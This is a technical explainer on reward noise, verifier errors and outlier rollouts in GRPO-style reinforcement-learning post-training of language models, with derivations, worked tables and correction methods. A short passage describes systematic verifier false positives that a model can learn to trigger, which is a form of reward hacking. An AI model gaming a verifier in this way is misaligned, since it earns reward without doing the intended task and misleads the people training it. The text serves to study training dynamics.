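# Reward noise and outlier rollouts in reinforcement-learning post-training of language models

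## How a rollout's reward becomes an update

Reinforcement-learning post-training is a late stage in training a language model, after pretraining has taught it to continue text. A training program gives the model tasks, samples several attempts at each, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The method suits mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives that asymmetry as one reason to prefer the method to imitation of human-written answers. Another is that a model trained by imitation cannot surpass the people it imitates.

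Rewards are often wrong, and a few unusual rollouts can account for much of a parameter update. How much these errors and outliers help or harm training depends first on how the algorithm converts rewards into parameter changes.

### One training step

A training step starts from a prompt, such as a competition problem with a known answer. The model samples G complete responses, called rollouts, and the G rollouts for one prompt form a group. The model generates text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a probability given everything before it, so the probability of a whole rollout is the product of its token probabilities.

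A verifier then gives every rollout a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the verifier compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs the submitted code against a test suite, and the reward is usually 1 or 0. From the rewards the training program computes an advantage $A_i$ for each rollout, a signed weight that expresses how much better or worse it did than its group. The update for the prompt is, in its simplest form,

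$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, $y_i$ is the i-th rollout, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, or policy, with parameters θ. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes rollout $y_i$ more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so the update reinforces a wrong step in a successful solution as much as the step that corrected it.

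The best-known method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts for each question, made a single update, and then sampled again from the updated model. Groups of 8 or 16 rollouts are common now.

### From reward to advantage

GRPO's advantage is the reward in units of the group's own spread:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

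Subtracting the mean reduces the variance of the update. Earlier methods did this with a second neural network that predicted the expected reward, and GRPO's group average saves the memory and computation that such a network costs. The division by the standard deviation is more contentious. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), that leaves it out:

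$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

If one rollout in a group of 16 gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, about 0.24. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the success an advantage of √15, about 3.87, and each failure about −0.26. With eight successes, the mean and standard deviation are both 1/2, so each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no update.

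| Successes out of 16 | GRPO: each success | GRPO: each failure | Dr. GRPO: each success | Dr. GRPO: each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Under GRPO, a success among fifteen failures weighs nearly four times as much as a success in an evenly split group, compared with just under twice as much under Dr. GRPO. The table is symmetric, so a single failure among fifteen successes gets an advantage of −3.87 under GRPO.

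A group can contain a rollout with a large advantage and still produce a small update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with k successes among G rollouts, the GRPO update equals the average gradient direction of the successes minus that of the failures, times √(k(G−k))/G. In a group of 16, that multiplier is 0.24 for a lone success and 0.50 for an even split. The multiplier is about half as large for the lone success, but the positive part of the update comes entirely from that rollout, so its peculiarities are not averaged out. Dr. GRPO squares the multiplier, which gives 0.06 for the lone success and 0.25 for the even split. This difference explains the "difficulty bias" that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* describes in GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation gives very hard and very easy prompts more weight than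 they would otherwise get, though still less than prompts of medium difficulty.

Groups with identical rewards are common. If a model solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts in a group get the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight. DAPO, another GRPO variant, discards these groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

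Standardisation also caps the advantage, which matters when rewards are not binary. In a group of G rollouts, no reward can lie more than √(G−1) standard deviations from the mean, so GRPO's advantages cannot exceed 2.65 for 8 rollouts, 3.87 for 16 or 7.94 for 64. A lone success reaches this cap whatever the size of its reward. In a group of 16, a reward of 1,000 among fifteen zeros gets the same advantage as a reward of 1 would. Dr. GRPO has no such cap unless the rewards themselves are bounded.

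GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, whereas Dr. GRPO divides by a constant. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that GRPO therefore penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short wrong one, which may be part of why answers grow longer during training.

### Three things called clipping

Practitioners use the word "clipping" for three operations on three different quantities.

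Ratio clipping concerns how far a token's probability has moved. A training program often makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts, and after the first of these the model is no longer the one that sampled them. The importance ratio ρ of a token is its probability under the model being updated divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the clipped objective that GRPO inherited. For token t of rollout i it is

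$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1−ε to 1+ε with the nearer end of the range. With ε at 0.2, a token in a rewarded rollout stops contributing once its probability has risen by a fifth. A token in a penalised rollout stops contributing once its probability has fallen by a fifth. If the token has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps the full gradient and pulls it back.

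Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's ratio further past the limit. However, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that it limits neither the ratio nor the overall distance between the old and new models, since updates from other tokens can still move a clipped token's ratio further. The reference point also resets with every new batch, so small permitted changes accumulate. The same relative limit is much tighter in absolute terms for rare tokens: a token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, while one at 90% can never reach it. Murphy recounts that DAPO therefore raises only the upper limit, to 0.28.

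*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nothing in the objective bounds the advantage. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the lone success enters with its full advantage of 3.87. In exact arithmetic, the same is true of every update in a run that makes only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

When the advantage is negative and the ratio is far above 1, the minimum in the objective selects the unclipped term, which can grow without limit. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) traced several collapsed runs to this problem. The runs used TinyLoRA, a method that trains only a handful of parameters, and made one update per batch. Rounding differences between two computations of the same probability produced spurious ratios on improbable tokens. The errors were as large as several nats (three nats is a factor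 of 20). In one run the average reward fell from 0.59 to 0.01 and did not recover. A second limit on the ratio, for negative advantages only, kept the runs stable. Runs with ordinary LoRA, which trains more parameters, never had the problem.

Reward clipping acts earlier, on the score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive game reward with 1 and every negative one with −1 during training, so that the same learning rate could be used for games with very different score scales. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that this makes a reward of 1 indistinguishable from a reward of 1,000. Clipping is unnecessary for binary rewards, which have no extreme values, but it matters for continuous rewards, especially heavy-tailed ones, whose extreme values are frequent enough to dominate an average. *LongR* (2026),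 a method for training models to reason over long documents, has a reward term with an upper limit of 1 and no lower limit. Adding a lower limit of −1 raised its score on the LongBench v2 benchmark from 36.23 to 36.98, but a gain this small in a single comparison is weak evidence that the limit helps.

In GRPO-style training, capping the reward does not cap the advantage, because the reward is standardised afterwards. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, measures each reward relative to what the model earns without reasoning, sets negative differences to zero, and then standardises within the group. If only one rollout in a group of sixteen beats the baseline, its advantage is 3.87, even if the margin is tiny.

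Gradient-norm clipping comes last and acts on the whole update. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) proposed it in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* to deal with exploding gradients. If the update's length exceeds a threshold c, the program scales the update down to length c. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the usual threshold is 1.0, which gradients rarely exceed in supervised training, but in reinforcement learning their lengths vary widely from batch to batch.

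Gradient-norm clipping reduces the size of the gradient without changing its direction. If one token or rollout dominates the gradient, it still dominates after clipping, because clipping scales every contribution in the batch by the same factor. *How Low Can You Go* reports collapses that happened despite gradient-norm clipping.

### Drift, diversity and repeated attempts

Many recipes add a KL penalty, a term that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference copy, usually the model from before this stage. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that the penalty is meant to keep the model's outputs within the range where a learned reward model is accurate, and is therefore unnecessary with a rule-based verifier. Others have also dropped the penalty. For example, the training configuration in *Flexible Entropy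 Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) sets the coefficient to zero. The argument assumes that a rule-based verifier remains equally accurate as the model's outputs change, which may not be true.

Policy entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. When entropy collapses, all the rollouts in a group look alike, so training has few alternatives to compare. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the lower limit in ratio clipping raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it, with both genuine and random rewards.

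Evaluations often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at higher k measures what the model can reach with retries. Two methods can rank differently on these measures. In the comparison in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), a GRPO variant named GRPO-CARE scored slightly higher than plain GRPO on pass@1 (by half a point) but slightly lower on pass@4 (by 1.1 points).

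### When the reward is wrong

Reward noise is any difference between the reward a rollout gets and the reward the designer intended. With binary rewards, a false positive is a wrong rollout that earns a reward, as when a thin test suite passes a faulty program. A false negative is a correct rollout that doesn't, as when a string comparison fails to match "0.5" with "1/2". The false positive rate is the share of wrong rollouts that are rewarded, and the false negative rate is the share of correct rollouts that are not. Subtracting both rates from one gives Youden's J, which measures how much better the verifier is than chance. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) add that the designer chooses what the intended reward is. If the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive.

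The effect of a verifier error depends on the other rewards in the group. Suppose eight of sixteen rollouts are correct and the verifier also accepts one wrong rollout. The wrong rollout gets an advantage of 0.88, the same as each correct one. If all sixteen are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that rollout gets an advantage of 3.87 and the update comes entirely from the error. Without the error, the group would have contributed nothing. On a prompt that the model never solves, a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers at random will produce an update made entirely of error in 56% of groups of sixteen. False negatives can have an equally large effect on easy prompts. If all sixteen rollouts are correct and the verifier rejects one, that correct rollout gets an advantage of −3.87. On hard prompts, if the verifier rejects the only correct rollout, the group contributes nothing to the update.

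The effect of a reward error also depends on whether it recurs. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error that is independent of the prompt and the rollout once one knows whether the rollout is correct. The standard model is a biased coin that flips some verdicts. Systematic error depends on the prompt or on some property of the rollout. For example, a verifier might accept any answer that contains a certain word, or reject any that uses a certain notation. Random error rewards unrelated wrong answers at different times, so the mistaken updates partly cancel over many groups, while systematic error pushes the model in the same direction each time.

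A verifier's measured error rate therefore stays constant through training if the errors are random, but can rise or fall if they are systematic, because the model can learn to trigger or avoid them. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model produces its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, and the formulas above support this, since they don't include the intended reward.

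### Two senses of "outlier"

A rollout can be an outlier because its reward is far from those of the rest of its group, as with a lone success, or because it is improbable under the model. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability as a whole, so a rollout counts as improbable if it is much less likely than the model's typical answers of similar length, or if it contains tokens to which the model assigned almost no probability.

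A rollout can have an unusual reward without unusual wording, or unusual wording without an unusual reward. On a hard problem, fifteen rollouts may contain arithmetic errors while the sixteenth, written in the same routine phrases with every token likely, gets the answer right. A rollout may also switch language halfway through and still reach the correct answer, and if the other fifteen are correct too, its advantage is zero. An unusual reward affects the update through the advantage, while unusual wording affects it through the token probabilities and their ratios. *R1-Reward* (2025) handles the two separately, limiting extreme probability ratios before they can overflow and discarding advantages more than three standard deviations from the mean. Applied within a single group of 16, the second rule would discard every lone success.

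Whether that would be a loss depends on whether lone successes are usually discoveries or mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that 56% of the answers to a standard set of about 7,400 competition problems come from small or easily listed sets. Nearly a quarter are whole numbers between −10 and 10. On those problems, guessing uniformly among the 21 values would produce at least one correct answer in more than half of all groups of sixteen. A lone success in such a group gets an advantage of 3.87 whether it is a lucky guess, the first sound solution to a problem the model had always failed, or a wrong answer the verifier accepted. Only evidence from training can settle whether discoveries or mistakes are more common, and what a model learns from each.

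## Theory of random reward errors

The simplest theory of reward noise covers random errors only. Let $e_+$ be the false positive rate and $e_-$ the false negative rate, and write $r^*$ for the intended reward and $\tilde r$ for the reward the verifier gave. A wrong rollout then earns $e_+$ on average and a correct one earns $1-e_-$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = e_+ + (1 - e_+ - e_-)\,r^* = e_+ + J\,r^*$$

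Random reward errors shrink the average reward difference between a correct and a wrong rollout from 1 to Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. They also give every rollout the same average bonus, equal to the false positive rate $e_+$, but subtracting the group mean removes it. Under Dr. GRPO, the expected advantage is therefore exactly J times its error-free value for groups of any size. With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, the expected advantage is 60% of its error-free value.

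GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that the errors multiply the GRPO update by $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where σ is the standard deviation of the intended rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the rewards given. With the same two error rates, a prompt that the model solves half the time keeps 61% of its signal, but one it solves 1% of the time keeps only 19%. Nearly all the spread in rewards on the harder prompt comes from false positives, and dividing by that spread shrinks the already small signal.

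### From one update to a whole run

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this to predict the course of training. They begin with a single prompt and two possible outcomes, a correct answer and a wrong one. The probability of a wrong answer is $w = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where z is a single parameter, so raising z makes wrong answers more likely.

The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 1−w for a wrong answer and −w for a correct one. Wrong answers turn up with probability w and correct ones with probability 1−w. Weighting each by its average advantage gives the average change in z, up to the learning rate η:

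$$w(1-w)A_{\text{wrong}} - (1-w)\,w\,A_{\text{correct}} = -w(1-w)\,(A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{wrong}})$$

Correct rollouts receive an average reward of $1-e_-$ and wrong ones $e_+$, a difference of $J$. Standardisation subtracts the same mean from both and divides both by $\tilde\sigma$, so their average advantages differ by $J/\tilde\sigma$. Here $\tilde\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q = 1-e_--Jw$ is the share of rollouts that the verifier rewards.

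Finally, a small change in z changes w by w(1−w) times as much. Treating training steps as continuous time gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, the probability of a wrong answer falls towards 0. If J is zero, the probability has no tendency to change. If J is below zero, the probability rises towards 1, and training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues call the change at J = 0 a phase transition, and the direction also switched there in their runs on Python problems with simulated errors.

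A verifier can meet this condition while making many mistakes. One that rejects 70% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.1, and the equation still predicts that the model will learn. It also predicts that learning is fastest at medium difficulty, because w²(1−w)² peaks at w = 0.5 and is zero at w = 0 and w = 1.

The fuller version of the model divides answers into several modes, which are recurring ways of solving or failing the problem. The sign of J still determines whether the wrong modes lose or gain probability overall. When J is positive, the correct mode that was most likely at the start eventually gets all the probability. The same loss of diversity occurs with a perfect verifier, so reward errors do not cause it.

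### Rate and outcome

As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, a result Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". Their rule of thumb is that training needs about twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

That rule is right for a prompt of medium difficulty with equal error rates. Elsewhere the speed depends on $J/\tilde\sigma$, not on J alone. The table shows how long a prompt takes to move through three stages according to the equation, in units of 1/η steps. Both noisy verifiers have a J of 0.6.

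| Probability of a wrong answer | No errors | 40% false positives only | 40% false negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.999 to 0.9 | 58 | 817 | 75 |
| From 0.8 to 0.2 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| From 0.2 to 0.01 | 17 | 22 | 84 |

In the middle stage, both kinds of error increase the number of steps by about 60%, close to the 67% that the rule of thumb implies. At the start, false positives multiply the time by 14 and false negatives by only 1.3. At the end, false negatives have the larger effect, multiplying the time by 5.

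The late stage has a simple explanation. If the model nearly always succeeds and the verifier never rejects a correct answer, almost every reward is 1. A rare wrong answer then stands out, and dividing by the small standard deviation gives it a large negative advantage. False negatives keep the standard deviation from shrinking, so the wrong answer no longer stands out. As w approaches 0, the equation gives

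$$w \approx \frac{4}{\eta^2 J\,t^2}\ \text{ if } e_- = 0, \qquad w \approx \frac{\sqrt{e_-(1-e_-)}}{\eta J\,t}\ \text{ if } e_- > 0$$

Cutting the remaining errors by a factor of 100 takes 10 times as many steps without false negatives and 100 times as many with them. Any nonzero false negative rate eventually causes this slower decay, though a very small one does so only late in training.

Rad and colleagues cite this result to explain why, at a J of 0.3, their run with only false negatives beat their run with only false positives. But the result predicts the opposite order, and the first row of the table gives a better explanation. Their model started at about 13% accuracy, and at that level the advantage gap is 2.3 times as large with false negatives alone as with false positives alone. The equation therefore implies that false positives do more damage on prompts the model mostly fails,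 and false negatives do more on prompts it mostly solves.

"Rate, not fate" also holds only with unlimited training. Suppose a prompt starts at 20% accuracy and the run ends when error-free training would have reached 99%. Training with the verifier that has 40% false positives reaches about 98%, and training with the one that has 40% false negatives reaches about 94%. On a prompt that starts at 0.1% accuracy, the errors can eliminate nearly all of the improvement. Gupta and Joshi's survey likewise concludes that random errors lower final accuracy under a fixed budget.

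More computation does not always make up for the time lost to reward errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* used more rollouts per prompt and found that the accuracy gap persisted. This is a weaker test of the theory than it appears, because extra rollouts make each update less variable but do not change J or add training steps.

A KL penalty changes the endpoint of training, because its pull toward the reference model balances the push from the reward at some accuracy between 0 and 1. Rad and colleagues show that this balance point is unique and stable. It is above the reference model's accuracy if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and below it if J is negative. The penalty therefore prevents a misleading verifier from driving accuracy to 0.

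El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, for positive J, errors always lower the balance point. In their model, which assumes that each step solves the penalised problem exactly, the balance point satisfies

$$\frac{\text{odds of success after training}}{\text{odds of success under the reference}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\tilde\sigma}\right)$$

where β is the KL coefficient. How much this matters depends on J relative to β. The standard deviation of a binary reward is at most 1/2, so with *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of 0.04 and a J of 0.6 the exponent is at least 30. Both the clean and the noisy balance points are then practically 100%. With J at 0.05 and equal error rates the exponent is only about 2.5, and a prompt that the reference model solves 20% of the time would stop at about 75%. The penalty costs more in the equation of Rad and colleagues, because there the push from the reward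 fades as a prompt nears being solved.

A prompt the model never solves stays unsolved under any verifier. At w = 1 the right-hand side of the equation is zero, because every rollout is wrong and the verifier is equally likely to accept any of them. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can reweight the solutions a model already produces but cannot reliably add new ones. A real language model gives every sequence some tiny probability, so w is never exactly 1, but a success rate of one in a billion is effectively zero.

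### What the equation assumes

The most important assumption is that the errors are random. If the verifier always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, that kind can become more common during training even when J averaged over all answers is high. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with rewards from incomplete test suites, whose errors occur naturally, and in two model families the share of false positives stayed flat over the runs instead of falling toward zero.

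The error rates must also stay constant, or at least keep J positive. Rad and colleagues point out that if the rates drift, the equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but predicting the endpoint also requires predicting the drift. Learning on each prompt depends on that prompt's own J, so a positive average J can hide prompts on which the verifier is worse than chance.

The equation describes the average update over infinitely many rollouts, while a real group has perhaps 16. If the model solves a prompt once in a thousand attempts, 98% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer. False positives in those groups produce updates with no preferred direction on average, but each update moves the model towards some wrong answer. Rad and colleagues compare this random movement to genetic drift. The movement's typical size is proportional to the learning rate and inversely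 proportional to the square root of the group size. It continues even at J = 0, where the average movement is zero.

The model also treats each prompt separately, although in a real network all prompts share the same parameters. It assumes steps small enough that the importance ratios stay near 1 and ratio clipping never acts, so the equation cannot predict how clipping changes the effect of noisy rewards.

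### Correcting the rewards

If the error rates are known, the training program can replace each reward with one that is right on average. The corrected reward needs a value $c_1$ for accepted rollouts and $c_0$ for rejected ones such that correct rollouts average 1 and wrong ones average 0:

$$(1-e_-)\,c_1 + e_-\,c_0 = 1, \qquad e_+\,c_1 + (1-e_+)\,c_0 = 0$$

The solution is to subtract the false positive rate and divide by J:

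$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_+}{J}$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, a reward of 1 becomes 1.5 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.17. A correct rollout gets 1.5 with probability 0.7 and −0.17 with probability 0.3, which averages to 1. A wrong one gets 1.5 with probability 0.1 and −0.17 with probability 0.9, which averages to 0. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the backward correction in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula, which they adapted from work on classifiers trained with mislabelled data.

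The correction removes the bias but increases the variance. The corrected reward has variance $e_-(1-e_-)/J^2$ for a correct rollout and $e_+(1-e_+)/J^2$ for a wrong one. In the example these are 0.58 and 0.25. If $e_+$ rises to 0.4 and $e_-$ to 0.5, J falls to 0.1, the corrected rewards become 6 and −4, and both variances are about 25. The mean rewards of correct and wrong rollouts still differ by only 1, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 5.

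The rates also become harder to measure as J shrinks. A bound from El Mansouri and colleagues shows that, for a J of 0.6, about 2,400 correct and 2,400 wrong answers with known labels are enough to estimate J to within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence. For a J of 0.1, the bound requires about 88,000 of each.

When the correction uses the same error rates for every prompt, it only multiplies every advantage by 1/J under Dr. GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes the constant. The signal and the noise grow together, as they would with a higher learning rate. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and would cancel most of that increase. The lasting effect is that terms the correction doesn't scale, such as the KL penalty, fall to J times their previous relative weight. Separate rates for each prompt would also restore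 weight to the prompts with the noisiest verdicts, but El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of rates throughout and leave prompt-specific rates to future work.

Under GRPO, applying the backward correction before group normalisation has no effect when J is positive. The correction then only multiplies all the rewards by the same positive number and adds the same constant to each, and standardising the rewards removes both changes.

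El Mansouri and colleagues get around this by replacing the standard deviation as well. The variance of the corrected rewards is the variance of the true rewards plus the variance that the errors add, which can be calculated from the error rates. They subtract the added variance and divide by the square root of what remains. In small groups, the resulting estimate of the true variance can be negative. For example, if the verifier accepts one of 16 rollouts and the false positive rate is 0.1, the estimate is −0.06, because false positives alone would be expected to produce 1.6 acceptances among 16 wrong answers. The method then substitutes a small positive floor, which determines the size of the accepted rollout's advantage.

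The forward correction of Cai and colleagues avoids dividing by J, and Gupta and Joshi note that it needs only the false negative rate. The names come from supervised learning. There, according to *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026), the backward method corrects the loss, while the forward method passes the model's predictions through the error rates before comparing them with the noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to choose weights for the rollouts that make the average update point in the clean direction. A weight of $e_-$ for accepted rollouts and $e_--1$ for rejected ones does this:

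$$\text{correct: } (1-e_-)e_- + e_-(e_--1) = 0, \qquad \text{wrong: } e_+e_- + (1-e_+)(e_--1) = -J$$

With a false negative rate of 0.3, the weights are +0.3 and −0.7. Correct rollouts have no effect on average, and wrong ones become less likely. The update is still J times the clean one, so this method restores the direction but not the size. Its advantage is that the weights stay moderate however small J becomes.

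These weights equal the noisy reward minus a fixed baseline of $1-e_-$, the average reward of a correct rollout. Subtracting the group mean afterwards cancels this baseline, so the result is the same as with no correction. Without that subtraction, a group in which the verifier rejects every rollout still produces an update, whereas GRPO would skip that group.

### Errors shared by a whole group

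All of this assumes that the verifier makes each mistake independently. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, analyse the opposite extreme, in which the verifier, with probability p, inverts every verdict in a group at once. Each reward r becomes 1−r. The mean m becomes 1−m and the standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage changes sign and keeps its size. Averaging over the two cases gives

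$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

Both error rates equal p here, so J is also 1−2p. The identity is exact for GRPO with any group size, and it holds for both binary rewards and rewards between 0 and 1. At a flip rate of 10%, every group keeps 80% of its expected signal.

The identity does not hold when each rollout's reward is flipped separately with the same probability, even though each expected reward is unchanged. The number of rewarded rollouts then varies, and so does the standard deviation. Because the advantage is divided by that standard deviation, its average can't be found by averaging the numerator and denominator separately. In an evenly split group of 16, separate flips at 10% reduce the average advantage to 81% of its noise-free value, close to the 80% from whole-group flips. For a lone success among fifteen failures, the average advantage falls to 59%, from 3.87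 to 2.28, mostly because false positives add other rewarded rollouts to the group.

Flipping a whole group's rewards together differs most from flipping them separately when every answer in the group is wrong. If the whole group is flipped, every reward becomes 1, but the rewards are still equal, so the update is still zero. Separate flips usually produce an update that is entirely error. Results from whole-group flips are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a verifier that misjudges individual answers.

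Even when the whole group shares the same errors, the false positive and false negative rates do not fully determine how noise affects the advantages. Plesner and colleagues also consider two independent draws per group, one that turns all passes into failures and one that turns all failures into passes. If each has a 10% probability, the advantages stay intact in 81% of groups, vanish in 18% and reverse in 1%. A single draw that flips every reward in the group with 10% probability leaves the advantages intact in 90% of groups and reverses them in 10%. Both schemes have the same error rates and the same expected advantage, but the variance is half as large with two draws. The two-draw scheme cannot show which kind of error is worse, because swapping its false positive and false negative rates changes nothing.

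The identity fails if some rewards are never flipped. In the experiments of Plesner and colleagues, an answer without a code block receives −0.25, and the simulated errors don't change that penalty. Answers with code earn more than −0.25 on average whether or not the group is flipped, so the model learns to produce code blocks even at p = 0.5, where the test results carry no information.

Ratio clipping also breaks the identity. If a token in a rewarded rollout has an importance ratio above the upper limit, clipping removes its gradient when the advantage is correct. When the sign is reversed, the minimum in the objective selects the unclipped term, and the token gets the full gradient in the opposite direction. The average gradient is therefore −pA times the gradient of the ratio, which pulls the ratio back towards the clipping range, whereas the identity would give zero because the clean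 gradient is zero. Clipping does not affect the identity on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1. On later updates from the same batch, reward errors push back tokens whose ratios have moved outside the range, and at p = 0.5 this pull is all that remains of the expected update.

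## Theory of extreme rewards and rare successes

The equations for random errors describe the average update over many groups. The update from a single group can differ greatly from that average, because one extreme reward changes the advantage of every other rollout in the group.

### One extreme reward among eight

Suppose a scorer gives seven rollouts the rewards 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.2, so GRPO gives them advantages from −1.5 to +1.5. If an eighth rollout gets a reward of 50, the mean rises to 6.69 and the standard deviation to 16.4.

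| Reward | GRPO, seven rollouts | GRPO, with the outlier | Dr. GRPO, seven rollouts | Dr. GRPO, with the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.50 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −6.49 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −6.19 |
| 0.8 | +1.50 | −0.36 | +0.30 | −5.89 |
| 50 | – | +2.65 | – | +43.31 |

The rollout with a reward of 0.8 was the best of the seven, but training now makes it less likely. An eighth reward of just over 2.9 would be enough to make its advantage negative, because the group mean would then exceed 0.8.

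GRPO's division by the standard deviation shrinks the gap between the best and worst of the original seven from 3 to 0.04, so the update hardly distinguishes them. It also removes most of the information about the outlier's size, since a reward of 5 in its place would have received nearly the same advantage, 2.63.

Dr. GRPO keeps the advantage gap of 0.6 between the best and worst of the other rollouts, but gives the outlier an advantage of about 43. The sum of the squared advantages, a rough measure of how much variance a group adds to the update, rises from 0.28 to 2,144. That is about as much as 7,700 groups without an outlier would add, so in a batch of a few hundred prompts this one rollout would determine the direction of the update.

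Capping rewards at 1 before standardising would avoid both problems here. The outlier would get +1.75, and the rollout with a reward of 0.8 would keep +0.95. But setting a cap requires knowing in advance which rewards are implausible. When that isn't known, an alternative is to use robust estimators, for example by centring on the median.

### The largest possible advantage

The cap on GRPO's advantages follows from the definition of the standard deviation. Suppose one reward lies d above the group mean. The other G−1 deviations must sum to −d, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal −d/(G−1). The variance is therefore at least

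$$\frac{1}{G}\left(d^2 + \frac{d^2}{G-1}\right) = \frac{d^2}{G-1}$$

so d is at most √(G−1) standard deviations. This bound assumes the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by G. The sample standard deviation divides by G−1 and is slightly larger, which lowers the bound to (G−1)/√G. For sixteen rollouts that is 3.75 instead of 3.87.

Papers sometimes mix the population and sample standard deviations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the advantage with the population standard deviation but states the bound for the sample one. The advantage of a single success in a group of sixteen exceeds that bound. The error is harmless because the paper's later theorem on clipping uses the population bound, √(G−1).

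### Near-equal rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation causes the opposite problem when rewards are almost equal. Suppose a learned scorer rates eight equally good answers, and its scores differ only by random errors of about 0.001. Standardising rescales those errors to a standard deviation of 1, so the group gets as much weight as one with real differences in quality.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, formalise this in a study of language models trained as agents on multi-step tasks. They split each reward into the average reward for that rollout plus a random error with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If RV is the total variance of the rewards for a prompt and s is the gradient of a rollout's log-probability, the mean squared error of the GRPO update is at least

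$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\mathrm{RV}}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s\rVert^2$$

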